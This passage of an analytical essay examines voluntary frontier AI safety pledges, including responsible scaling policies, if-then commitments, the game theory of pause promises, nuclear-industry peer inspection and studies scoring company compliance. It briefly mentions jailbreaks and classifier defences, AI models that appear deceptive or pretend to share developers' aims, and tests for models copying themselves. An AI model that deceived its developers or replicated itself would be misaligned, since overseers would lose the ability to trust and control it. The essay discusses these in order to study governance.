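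Nuclear power may be a closer comparison. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, as a body of frontier AI developers would. But regulation limited competition among them, and the institute could turn to a government regulator when persuasion failed. It did so twice, and once the regulator ordered a shutdown.

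## The argument that revisable pledges still do useful work

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the idea, the nonprofit METR described the policies as a first step that developers could take by themselves, and said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Paul Christiano wrote a month later that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer. The people who designed these first frontier safety frameworks defended them on the more modest ground that a company may act differently for years because of a policy it could rewrite at any time.

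Two of the main defenders have a stake in the argument. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic and helped draft its first policy. Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, and he joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. But they know things about how the policy worked inside the company that almost no outsider could know, and some of what Karnofsky has written about it is unflattering.

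### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the reasoning behind these frameworks. At the centre of each is what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment, a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. It involves a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. If a model's advice would give this person a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice from determined users. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them.

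With a commitment this specific, researchers know what to test for. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but that is out of the question. Researchers can get some of that information by asking volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe. They can also have a human expert stand in for the model in a chat with novices, note which questions the novices need help with, and turn those questions into an automatic test. The cheapest method, and the most common in 2024, was to ask the model exam-style questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on these probably isn't dangerous, but one that does well might or might not be.

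People who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect it to bring in safeguards soon, while someone who never expects them will think it will require little more than testing. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that companies give up possible future profits much more readily than profits they are already making. This makes it easier to get companies to sign, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what they will do once they are making those profits.

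### Preparing in advance

Christiano supported Anthropic's first policy largely because he thought it would make protective measures urgent. A company that expects its models to reach a threshold in two years can work out how many security engineers it needs to hire now. Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment paper that Anthropic said several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for an ASL-3 model.

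The clearest success Karnofsky has described is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required strong protection against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers, and Karnofsky says they prioritised this work largely because of the RSP.

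Much of the difficulty was organisational. Engineers had to fit the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had set off a filter, decide which customers deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. These people had different managers and other work to do, but they had a reason to cooperate because the goal was public and the company's leaders backed it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this level of protection without something like the RSP, though he isn't sure it was worth the effort.

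Nobody can know what Anthropic would have done without its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and a company that sells to businesses would want to avoid helping a poisoner anyway. Still, Karnofsky's account of the policy's effects is more credible because he reports worse results in security. The RSP led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal files as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky worries that this took attention away from duller work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights.

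The main objection is that a deadline motivates people only if they think they can meet it. Staff generally understood the RSP to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next levels, and Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

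He concluded that a policy should set ambitious but achievable targets, just as he runs faster when trying to beat his personal best than when trying to beat the world record. This is sensible advice for a manager, but it changes what outsiders can learn from the targets. Anthropic had originally based its safeguards on what would keep the risk low. If keeping people safe requires more than a developer can achieve, meeting achievable targets is evidence of effort but doesn't show that the danger is under control.

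### Copying between companies

A careful company can also affect models it will never train, if its competitors copy its policy. When Hubinger wrote his post in October 2023, only Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy. By the end of the Seoul summit seven months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks too, and the other signatories had promised to write their own.

The order of events fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much was due to Anthropic. METR was advising several parties on such policies in 2023, and the British government was asking companies for safety policies before its summit that November. Some of the frameworks would probably have appeared anyway.

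Some of the detail also got lost, since a document's format is much easier to copy than the parts that might cost money. Google DeepMind's first framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but, as Karnofsky pointed out in 2024, left the company to decide case by case which safeguards a capability required. If a model reached a warning level too early, Google could pause the work or add precautions, such as better tests. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* had worried about this kind of copying, in which a reckless company publishes a weak, vague policy of its own.

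Karnofsky once expected companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects a company with committed staff to do something visibly good, such as publishing a detailed report on its models' risks, and its competitors to feel pressure to match it. He admits that Anthropic's current policy doesn't force such a report to be any good. The pressure would have to come from outsiders who read several long technical documents and care about the differences between them.

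Competitors can copy a retreat too. When Anthropic dropped its original pause commitment in February 2026, it gave any other company that wanted to do the same an example to point to. Karnofsky replied that, like the sceptics, he didn't believe any frontier company would unilaterally slow down much because of such a policy, so admitting it would do limited harm.

### A standard that people can cite

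In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano argued that a specific public policy gives people something to criticise. He praised Anthropic's policy for naming the test results that would trigger stronger safeguards, and thought those tests were over 90% likely to give a warning before an irreversible catastrophe. But he objected that the company's board could approve changes without effective independent oversight. A general promise to be careful would not have allowed such detailed criticism.

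Employees can also use the text of a pledge to question proposed changes. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 safeguards and wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed they met the standard. According to Karnofsky, when someone has since proposed changing how the filters work or exempting a customer from them, colleagues have often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. This makes careless changes less likely, though it doesn't prevent any particular change.

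An outside reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* later compared two versions of Anthropic's policy. Under the first, it was not acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. Under the second, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. The reader was responding to an interview in which Karnofsky said that RSPs were never meant as promises to pause regardless of what others did. He has also said that Anthropic was responsible for giving people that impression, although it had always been able to revise the policy. Publishing the first version didn't stop Anthropic from changing it, but it let an outsider check what the company had promised.

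Written thresholds may also keep people from getting used to danger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, asks what AI abilities people in 2020 might have named as reasons to stop. Its list includes an AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post claims that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and that companies should therefore pause. A list written in hindsight proves little, because the writer can choose items that have already happened, but it does suggest that developers should write their thresholds early, before each new ability comes to seem normal. If a company can revise its policy, though, the thresholds can still shift with everyone's sense of what is normal.

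Critics worry most that a published policy will reassure people more than it restrains the company. One commenter on Christiano's post said RSPs create a perception of safety and help companies avoid accountability. Christiano partly sympathized. He thought a very good policy, implemented well, might cut the risk to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. But private companies might still cause a 1% risk of human extinction, and he thought people could reasonably refuse to call that "responsible". Nobody seems to have measured whether the policies have mostly helped critics or mostly calmed legislators.

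### From company policy to law

Hubinger's case for RSPs depended on governments eventually turning them into law. Researchers in 2023 had some idea of how to test what a model could do, but couldn't reliably tell what it would try to do. He therefore wanted companies to promise to stop scaling when models reached certain abilities, and to leave an explicit placeholder in their policies for how they would prove the most dangerous models safe. He hoped that by the time a model might be able to seize control from people, researchers would understand its inner workings well enough to rule out hidden aims. If they didn't, the law would block further scaling until they did.

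Karnofsky thought voluntary promises were a good start because governments find it easy to act when, say, 80% of an industry has accepted a safety standard and the other 20% is going ahead without it. He also thought early successes would make later ones easier, since people who get things done tend to gain influence. In 2024 he sketched a possible timetable in which one or two years of voluntary policies would lead to formal standards and outside audits, with regulation possible as soon as about two years after he wrote.

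Part of this has happened, since some large developers are now legally required to publish a framework. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that requiring a policy like an RSP was a substantial part of the most promising laws that had passed or come close to passing. But he didn't think legislators had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause in certain circumstances.

His explanation is also the best argument against this route. He found that policymakers care a great deal about what developers can do without slowing down much, so they are more willing to require what companies already do. This gives companies a large say in the law before anyone drafts it, and a company that wants weak rules has a reason to keep its own practices weak. The critical commenter on Christiano's post called this regulatory capture.

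Christiano answered that he had mostly seen people propose RSPs where the likely alternative was less action, and that he would have had serious doubts about them if he thought they made regulation harder. That's a reasonable test, but it depends on guessing what legislators would otherwise have done. Another reader, looking back at Hubinger's post, thought that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", but that RSPs backed by international regulation roughly could be.

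### Four ways to make a promise costly

A defender can agree that most pledges are cheap talk and look for ways to make them harder to fake. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner did this in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They took four kinds of costly signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), a study in international relations, where a government may need to convince a rival that it means what it says.

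| Kind of signal | When the company pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models, which would embarrass the company if it skipped the tests |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Years of outside checks on its AI systems or on how it uses its chips |
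| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the money by acting as it promised | Investment in models that people can understand more easily, which may later be cheaper to make safe |

These signals are less reliable when there is an enormous amount to gain from breaking a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. Much of its reasoning about states also applies to companies.

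A company pays sunk costs and instalment costs whether or not it keeps its promise, so neither makes breaking the promise less attractive. Suppose a testing facility costs $500 million and a reputation for safety brings in $2 billion of business. Sincere and insincere companies would both build the facility, so an outsider who saw it would learn little about whether its owner was sincere, though the tests might still be useful.

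Tying hands changes the incentive only if the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the promise. Bad publicity may not be enough, especially if the company expects to become so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's good opinion. Patell and Guest think a reducible cost is more promising because it could put real assets at stake. For example, a company could deposit $3 billion with a third party, get it back once reviewers confirmed that its safeguards worked, and lose it if it released the model early. Losing the deposit would outweigh a $2 billion gain from an early release, but not a $10 billion one.

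A promise can also outlast the intentions behind it, because the executives who made it may leave or may change their minds as the potential rewards get closer. A costly signal sent in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence about the same company in 2026.

Companies have taken some steps that cost them more than making a pledge. CSET's researchers cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost because Anthropic could not recover it later.

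In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model but gave access only to selected technology partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before others had similar tools. This probably cost Anthropic sales, but a company that cared only about money might have done the same to avoid blame for an attack and to advertise its model's power. The decision is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a pledge, though it's hard to say how much better.

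### When two companies have to choose

Even a sincere company may find it hard to keep a promise to pause if its competitors carry on. For example, two companies, A and B, might each be deciding whether to pause work on a dangerous model. The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits and its own share of the danger.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
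| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would rather pause together, for 3 each, than proceed together, for 1 each. But each company gets 1 more by proceeding, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, it gets 4 instead of 3, and if the other proceeds, it gets 1 instead of 0. So both proceed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

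Now suppose that A promises to pause no matter what B does. B can proceed and get 4, leaving A with 0. A's promise gives B no reason to stop, and A could improve its own result by breaking it. Investors and employees can see this, and will probably press A to break the promise.

"We pause if you pause" can work better if the companies make the choice repeatedly and can see what the other one does. Say they check on each other every month. If both keep pausing, B gets 3 a month. If B restarts, it gets 4 in the first month, but then A restarts too and B gets only 1 a month after that. Over three months, B gets 9 by pausing and 6 by restarting.

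B still does better by restarting if it thinks the current month is the last one that matters. Restarting gains B 1 immediately and loses it 2 in every later month. If there is a chance *p* each month that the arrangement will matter for another month, the expected number of later months is *p*/(1 − *p*). Pausing is at least as good for B when 2*p*/(1 − *p*) is at least 1, that is, when *p* is at least one third. Two ordinary businesses that expect to compete for years should meet this condition easily. But if the first company to build a very powerful model would never have to worry about its rival again, the later months might be worth almost nothing.

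The arrangement also fails if neither company can observe the other. Suppose A is 90% confident that B has paused. A expects 2.7 from pausing (90% of 3) and 3.7 from proceeding (90% of 4, plus 10% of 1). Proceeding is better by 1 at any level of confidence, even 100%, and B can't punish A for something it can't see. So trusting each other isn't enough, and each company also needs to know that the other would notice its own cheating.

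Observing an AI company is hard. Patell and Guest say that a rival would have to check both what a developer's known systems can do and that it has no powerful systems hidden elsewhere. The second check might require outsiders to track very large amounts of computing power. A company could also stop releasing models publicly while still training them for its own use. Karnofsky gave a similar reason for not wanting Anthropic to promise to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors' safeguards. The promise might force it into a very costly pause that nobody inside or outside the company thought was a good idea.

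METR's original proposal included an escape clause, which Campos had criticised as a white knight clause. It let a developer continue if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. The clause gives a company the second half of a conditional promise, the right to restart if others carry on. But it doesn't get anyone else to pause unless they have made a similar promise, and with ten developers, one that carries on could release the other nine from their pledges.

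Karnofsky doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the AI industry. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as a chance to catch up. Suppose company B doesn't believe the danger is real, and its payoff is 1 if both companies pause but 2 if both proceed. Company A can't persuade B to pause by threatening to resume its own work, because B would rather have both companies working. Evidence that changed B's mind might help, and so might a law that applied to both. Karnofsky declined to name the companies, so his claim is hard for outsiders to judge.

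### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear power companies did manage to supervise each other. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece by Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath. In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the body that King and Lenox contrasted with Responsible Care.

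INPO sends teams that include staff from other power companies to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The teams grade the plant, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can step in if a company ignores INPO. In the two-company example, inspections would let each company see what the other is doing, premiums would make carelessness more expensive, and the regulator could deal with a company that doesn't respond to either.

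The limits on competition also gave the companies less to gain from cheating. A company that skimped on safety couldn't take many customers from the others, while an accident at any plant would hurt them all. In the example, this is like cutting the reward for proceeding alone from 4 to 2. Each company would then do best to pause as long as it expected the other to pause too.

AI developers have only parts of this system. Staff from METR, an outside evaluator, now work inside Anthropic, but developers don't routinely inspect each other. Bhardwaj notes that Elon Musk has suggested peer review before the release of advanced models, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. No shared insurer adjusts developers' premiums after an inspection. Some governments now require safety documents, but the United States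 doesn't license frontier models as it licenses reactors.

Bhardwaj also warns against taking the comparison too far, because nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and a power station is harder to hide than a model's weights. He adds that private coordination between competitors can turn into a cartel or a publicity exercise unless public authorities back it. The timing also differs, because nuclear companies accepted inspections after an accident had turned much of the public against them, but AI developers would have to accept them while their sales are growing quickly.

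## How far companies have kept their promises

Nobody inspects AI companies the way the nuclear industry's institute inspects power stations, so researchers who want to know whether the companies have kept their promises rely mostly on what the companies publish. This works well for checking promises to publish something, but much less well for checking promises to guard model weights or test models properly.

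Public evidence suggests that the biggest developers have kept more of their promises than the smaller ones, and that nearly all of them have kept the promises that also helped their business. Companies have been less consistent about safety frameworks, and eight of the twenty that promised to publish one had not done so by late 2025.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of the White House commitments. They used their 30 yes-or-no indicators to score all 16 signatories on what each had disclosed by 31 December 2024.

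Wang and colleagues split the commitment to protect unreleased model weights into three indicators. Companies had promised to keep the weights in a secure environment, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to give access only to staff whose jobs require it. For each indicator, a company got a "yes" if Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence in one of its own public documents, and a "no" if they didn't.

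| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| The other 11 | No | No | No | 0% |

The average across the 16 companies is 17%, the lowest for any of the eight commitments. (One chart in the study gives Palantir three yeses here, which would raise the average to 23%. But the text lists Palantir among the 11 companies at zero and says that no company got full marks, so the chart is probably wrong.)

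A company's overall score is its number of yeses out of 30. OpenAI got 25, or 83%, Anthropic got 24 and Google got 23. Apple came last with four, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the study, and the Palantir entry seems to account for most of the difference.

This method gives more weight to commitments that Wang and colleagues split into more indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and the security of model weights has three, so a company that publishes many documents scores well. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49%.

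Small differences between companies, such as OpenAI's lead of one answer over Anthropic, don't mean much because the scoring left so much room for judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, which is reasonable for such vague promises. The whole team then discussed the rest.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. The gap probably reflects which companies signed in each round rather than how early they signed. Six of the July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which is typical of the later group. Large developers have more staff to write policies and more reason to publish them, and the commitments fitted their business better. Wang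 and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to tighten security around its model weights.

Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on the commitment to watermark AI-made audio and images or make them traceable in other ways. But half of the companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models, so the commitment didn't apply to them. Leaving those scores out would lower the overall average to about 50%. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84% on this commitment, which is still one of the better results.

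The companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only they had red-teamed for every risk the White House listed. None of the 16 met the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology.

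### What silence and disclosure can hide

A company given a "no" in this study may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so publicly. Security is the most obvious case, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues may also have missed some documents, since companies often bury or remove old web pages.

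If the companies had kept 80% of their promises but published evidence for only 65% of the ones they kept, the study would have given them a score of 52%. They would have received the same score if they had kept only 52% and published evidence for all of them. The second case is much worse, but the public record would look the same in both.

Wang and colleagues reasonably replied that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something useful without giving thieves much help. It is also fair to expect a company that wants credit for keeping a public promise to show what it did to keep it. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, although Anthropic itself judges whether it has done enough.

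A "yes" can also be misleading. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's July 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. To treat all the companies alike, Wang and colleagues left out press reports and leaks, so this story couldn't affect OpenAI's score.

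Google, Microsoft and Meta each got credit for covering AI systems in their bug bounties. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that all three bounties left out important problems, such as jailbreaks. He thought they still technically met the commitment because its wording was so loose, and that most companies were technically keeping most of the commitments, often with weak measures.

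He also found that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk that the White House text mentions by name. Meta replied that it tested for the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be a precursor. That test is relevant, since a model that can't break into other computers would have trouble spreading, but Meta had promised to give significant attention to self-replication itself.

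Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct conflicted with it. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. They were stricter with Salesforce, which claimed credit for its bug bounty but got none because it had never said that the bounty covered its AI systems.

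The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. A company might have run a bug bounty anyway. Wang and colleagues suggested that, six months after a pledge, companies report what they had done for each commitment. Those reports would help if companies also identified which actions were new.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these frameworks, showed the following in late 2025 for the sixteen original signatories and four that joined later.

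| Published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the twenty signatories had kept the promise, if only by publishing a document. None of the three Chinese signatories had, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found, and nor had some companies from France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

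This is probably the clearest evidence of broken promises in any of the studies. The companies made the promise voluntarily, it had a deadline, and outsiders can check whether they published. Some of the eight were not building the most capable models, so a missing framework arguably did less harm, but they could have considered that before they signed.

Many of the companies that did publish missed the deadline or fell short on the details. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that a majority of the original sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise. The test is demanding because a company that published a good framework but left out one required element would fail, as would one that published nothing.

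xAI shows why the date matters. It had only a draft by the Paris summit and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date too, and finished the framework in August 2025. METR's list counts xAI as having kept its promise, which is right as far as it goes, but the company was building and releasing frontier models during the months when it had no finished policy.

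Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but did not publish the model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, until mid-April. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. People outside Google were using the model for about three weeks before the card came out. That delay is short, and the tests may well have been thorough, but a company that can call a public release experimental can largely decide when its promise to report applies.

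### What the frameworks promise

A company keeps the Seoul promise only if its published framework contains what it agreed to include. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

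The scores are very low, but they measure the frameworks against a standard that the companies had not agreed to. The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that Siméon Campos, the early critic of responsible scaling policies and a co-author of the study, helped to write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their fairest comparison is probably among the companies themselves. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, using only practices that at least one company had already accepted.

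The Seoul text covers risk thresholds and a commitment to pause, but the companies' frameworks are often vague on both. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. In most of the frameworks, companies say only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", and don't make clear who has the final say. A framework can therefore formally meet the Seoul promise while omitting most of the detail needed to tell whether the company has broken it.

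Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, so a company could score well while ignoring its excellent framework, or badly because it hadn't written down its careful work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether developers follow their own frameworks. Outsiders could not determine this from public documents, and Anthropic and G42 had by then promised to commission outside reviews of it.

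### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, grades the companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent it to seven outside experts.

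The experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute turned the letters into numbers (A is 4, C is 2, F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas. The table compares the results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to November of that year.

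| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
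| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | – |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, enough to cross a grade boundary. Between the editions, two of the eight reviewers left and one joined, and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Given those changes, differences of a few hundredths are meaningless.

The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take more seriously, but still hard to interpret. For the first time, xAI did not return the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less to go on. DeepSeek had no framework and returned no survey in either edition, so part of its fall may come from a stricter panel or the new indicators. Meta's rise is easier to explain, because it published a fuller framework and answered the survey.

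### Grades are not a record of promises kept

The Index measures whether reviewers think a company's safety practices are good enough, not whether the company did what it said it would do. A company can do well on one and badly on the other.

DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F on the Index, and neither has a framework. Mistral had promised one, but DeepSeek never signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so it hasn't broken them. The Index also grades companies on many things that most of them never promised, such as a credible plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. No company got more than a D+ for that.

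Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its original pause commitment in February 2026, and the reviewers criticised it for this. Yet its grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, apparently because the new version was detailed and provided for outside reviews. Both judgements may be right, since a company can write a better policy while withdrawing its most important promise. A reader who looked only at the grade would not learn of the withdrawal.

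The institute hasn't always distinguished between whether companies keep their own commitments and whether they meet outside standards. Cumming (2025) announced the winter edition under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, but the text says that the practices fall short of "emerging global standards". In *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, Davies reported for Euronews that the same edition had found companies failing to meet their own commitments. Some companies were failing to meet them, but a C+ from a panel of experts isn't evidence of that.

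Both companies that replied to Davies answered in general terms. OpenAI said it invests heavily in safety research and tests its models rigorously, with independent experts as well as its own staff. Google DeepMind described its approach as "rigorous" and "science-led" and pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework. Neither company disputed a particular grade or named a particular promise it had kept, so the replies don't help much in deciding who was right.

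Like Wang and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute depends on what companies disclose. It says it can't verify their claims and has to assume their official reports are true. This can disadvantage candid companies. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its own staff's use of its models, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers could criticise OpenAI for this, but a competitor that did the same without disclosing it would have given them nothing specific to criticise.

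### Four weaker pause promises

The Index's most important conclusion about promises, which doesn't depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. It cites Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer thought that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also backslid.

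The Index gives much less detail about Google DeepMind and Meta than about Anthropic, so those two cases deserve more caution. But anyone can check the claim by comparing the old and new versions of each framework, without relying on the panel's judgement about how dangerous AI is.

Compliance studies can miss weakened promises. If a company promises to stop at a certain level of danger, then changes the promise before any model reaches that level, it never breaks the old version and can go on to keep the new one. A study that used only the current text would find full compliance. Stelling and colleagues therefore compared successive versions and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless companies publish a list of changes with reasons.

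All four companies also made the Seoul pause commitment, which has no exception for a competitor's conduct. But the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a defender could say that a company that openly rewrites its framework has stayed within the terms. On that reading, the commitment to pause required little more than public notice of a change.

According to the institute, all four companies also gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether this makes anyone less safe, but those who relied on the bans have a reason to trust the next policy less.

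### Objections to the Index

Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the Index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its model weights, so the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk, and that models open to independent scrutiny limit that power.

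This is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators. One is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which a company that gives away its weights can hardly do. Critics of open models would answer that this is the danger of releasing weights, but a scorecard can't settle that policy argument. The complaint doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, however. Meta published one when it too was releasing model weights, and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments knowing what kind of models it made.

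The reviewers' views are another reason for caution. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, are seriously worried about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so it is grading companies partly on whether they support its own campaign.

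A panel worried about AI risk will probably grade every company lower, so the Index is weak evidence that Google DeepMind deserves a C. It is better evidence that Google DeepMind does more on safety than xAI, because the same people graded both companies. The panel's views matter least on simple factual questions, such as whether a company has published a framework.

### Where the studies agree

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the top three in both the White House study and the Index, although the two used different questions, different judges and evidence from different years. Anthropic also came first in Stelling and colleagues' study of frameworks. These companies probably document more safety work than the others do.

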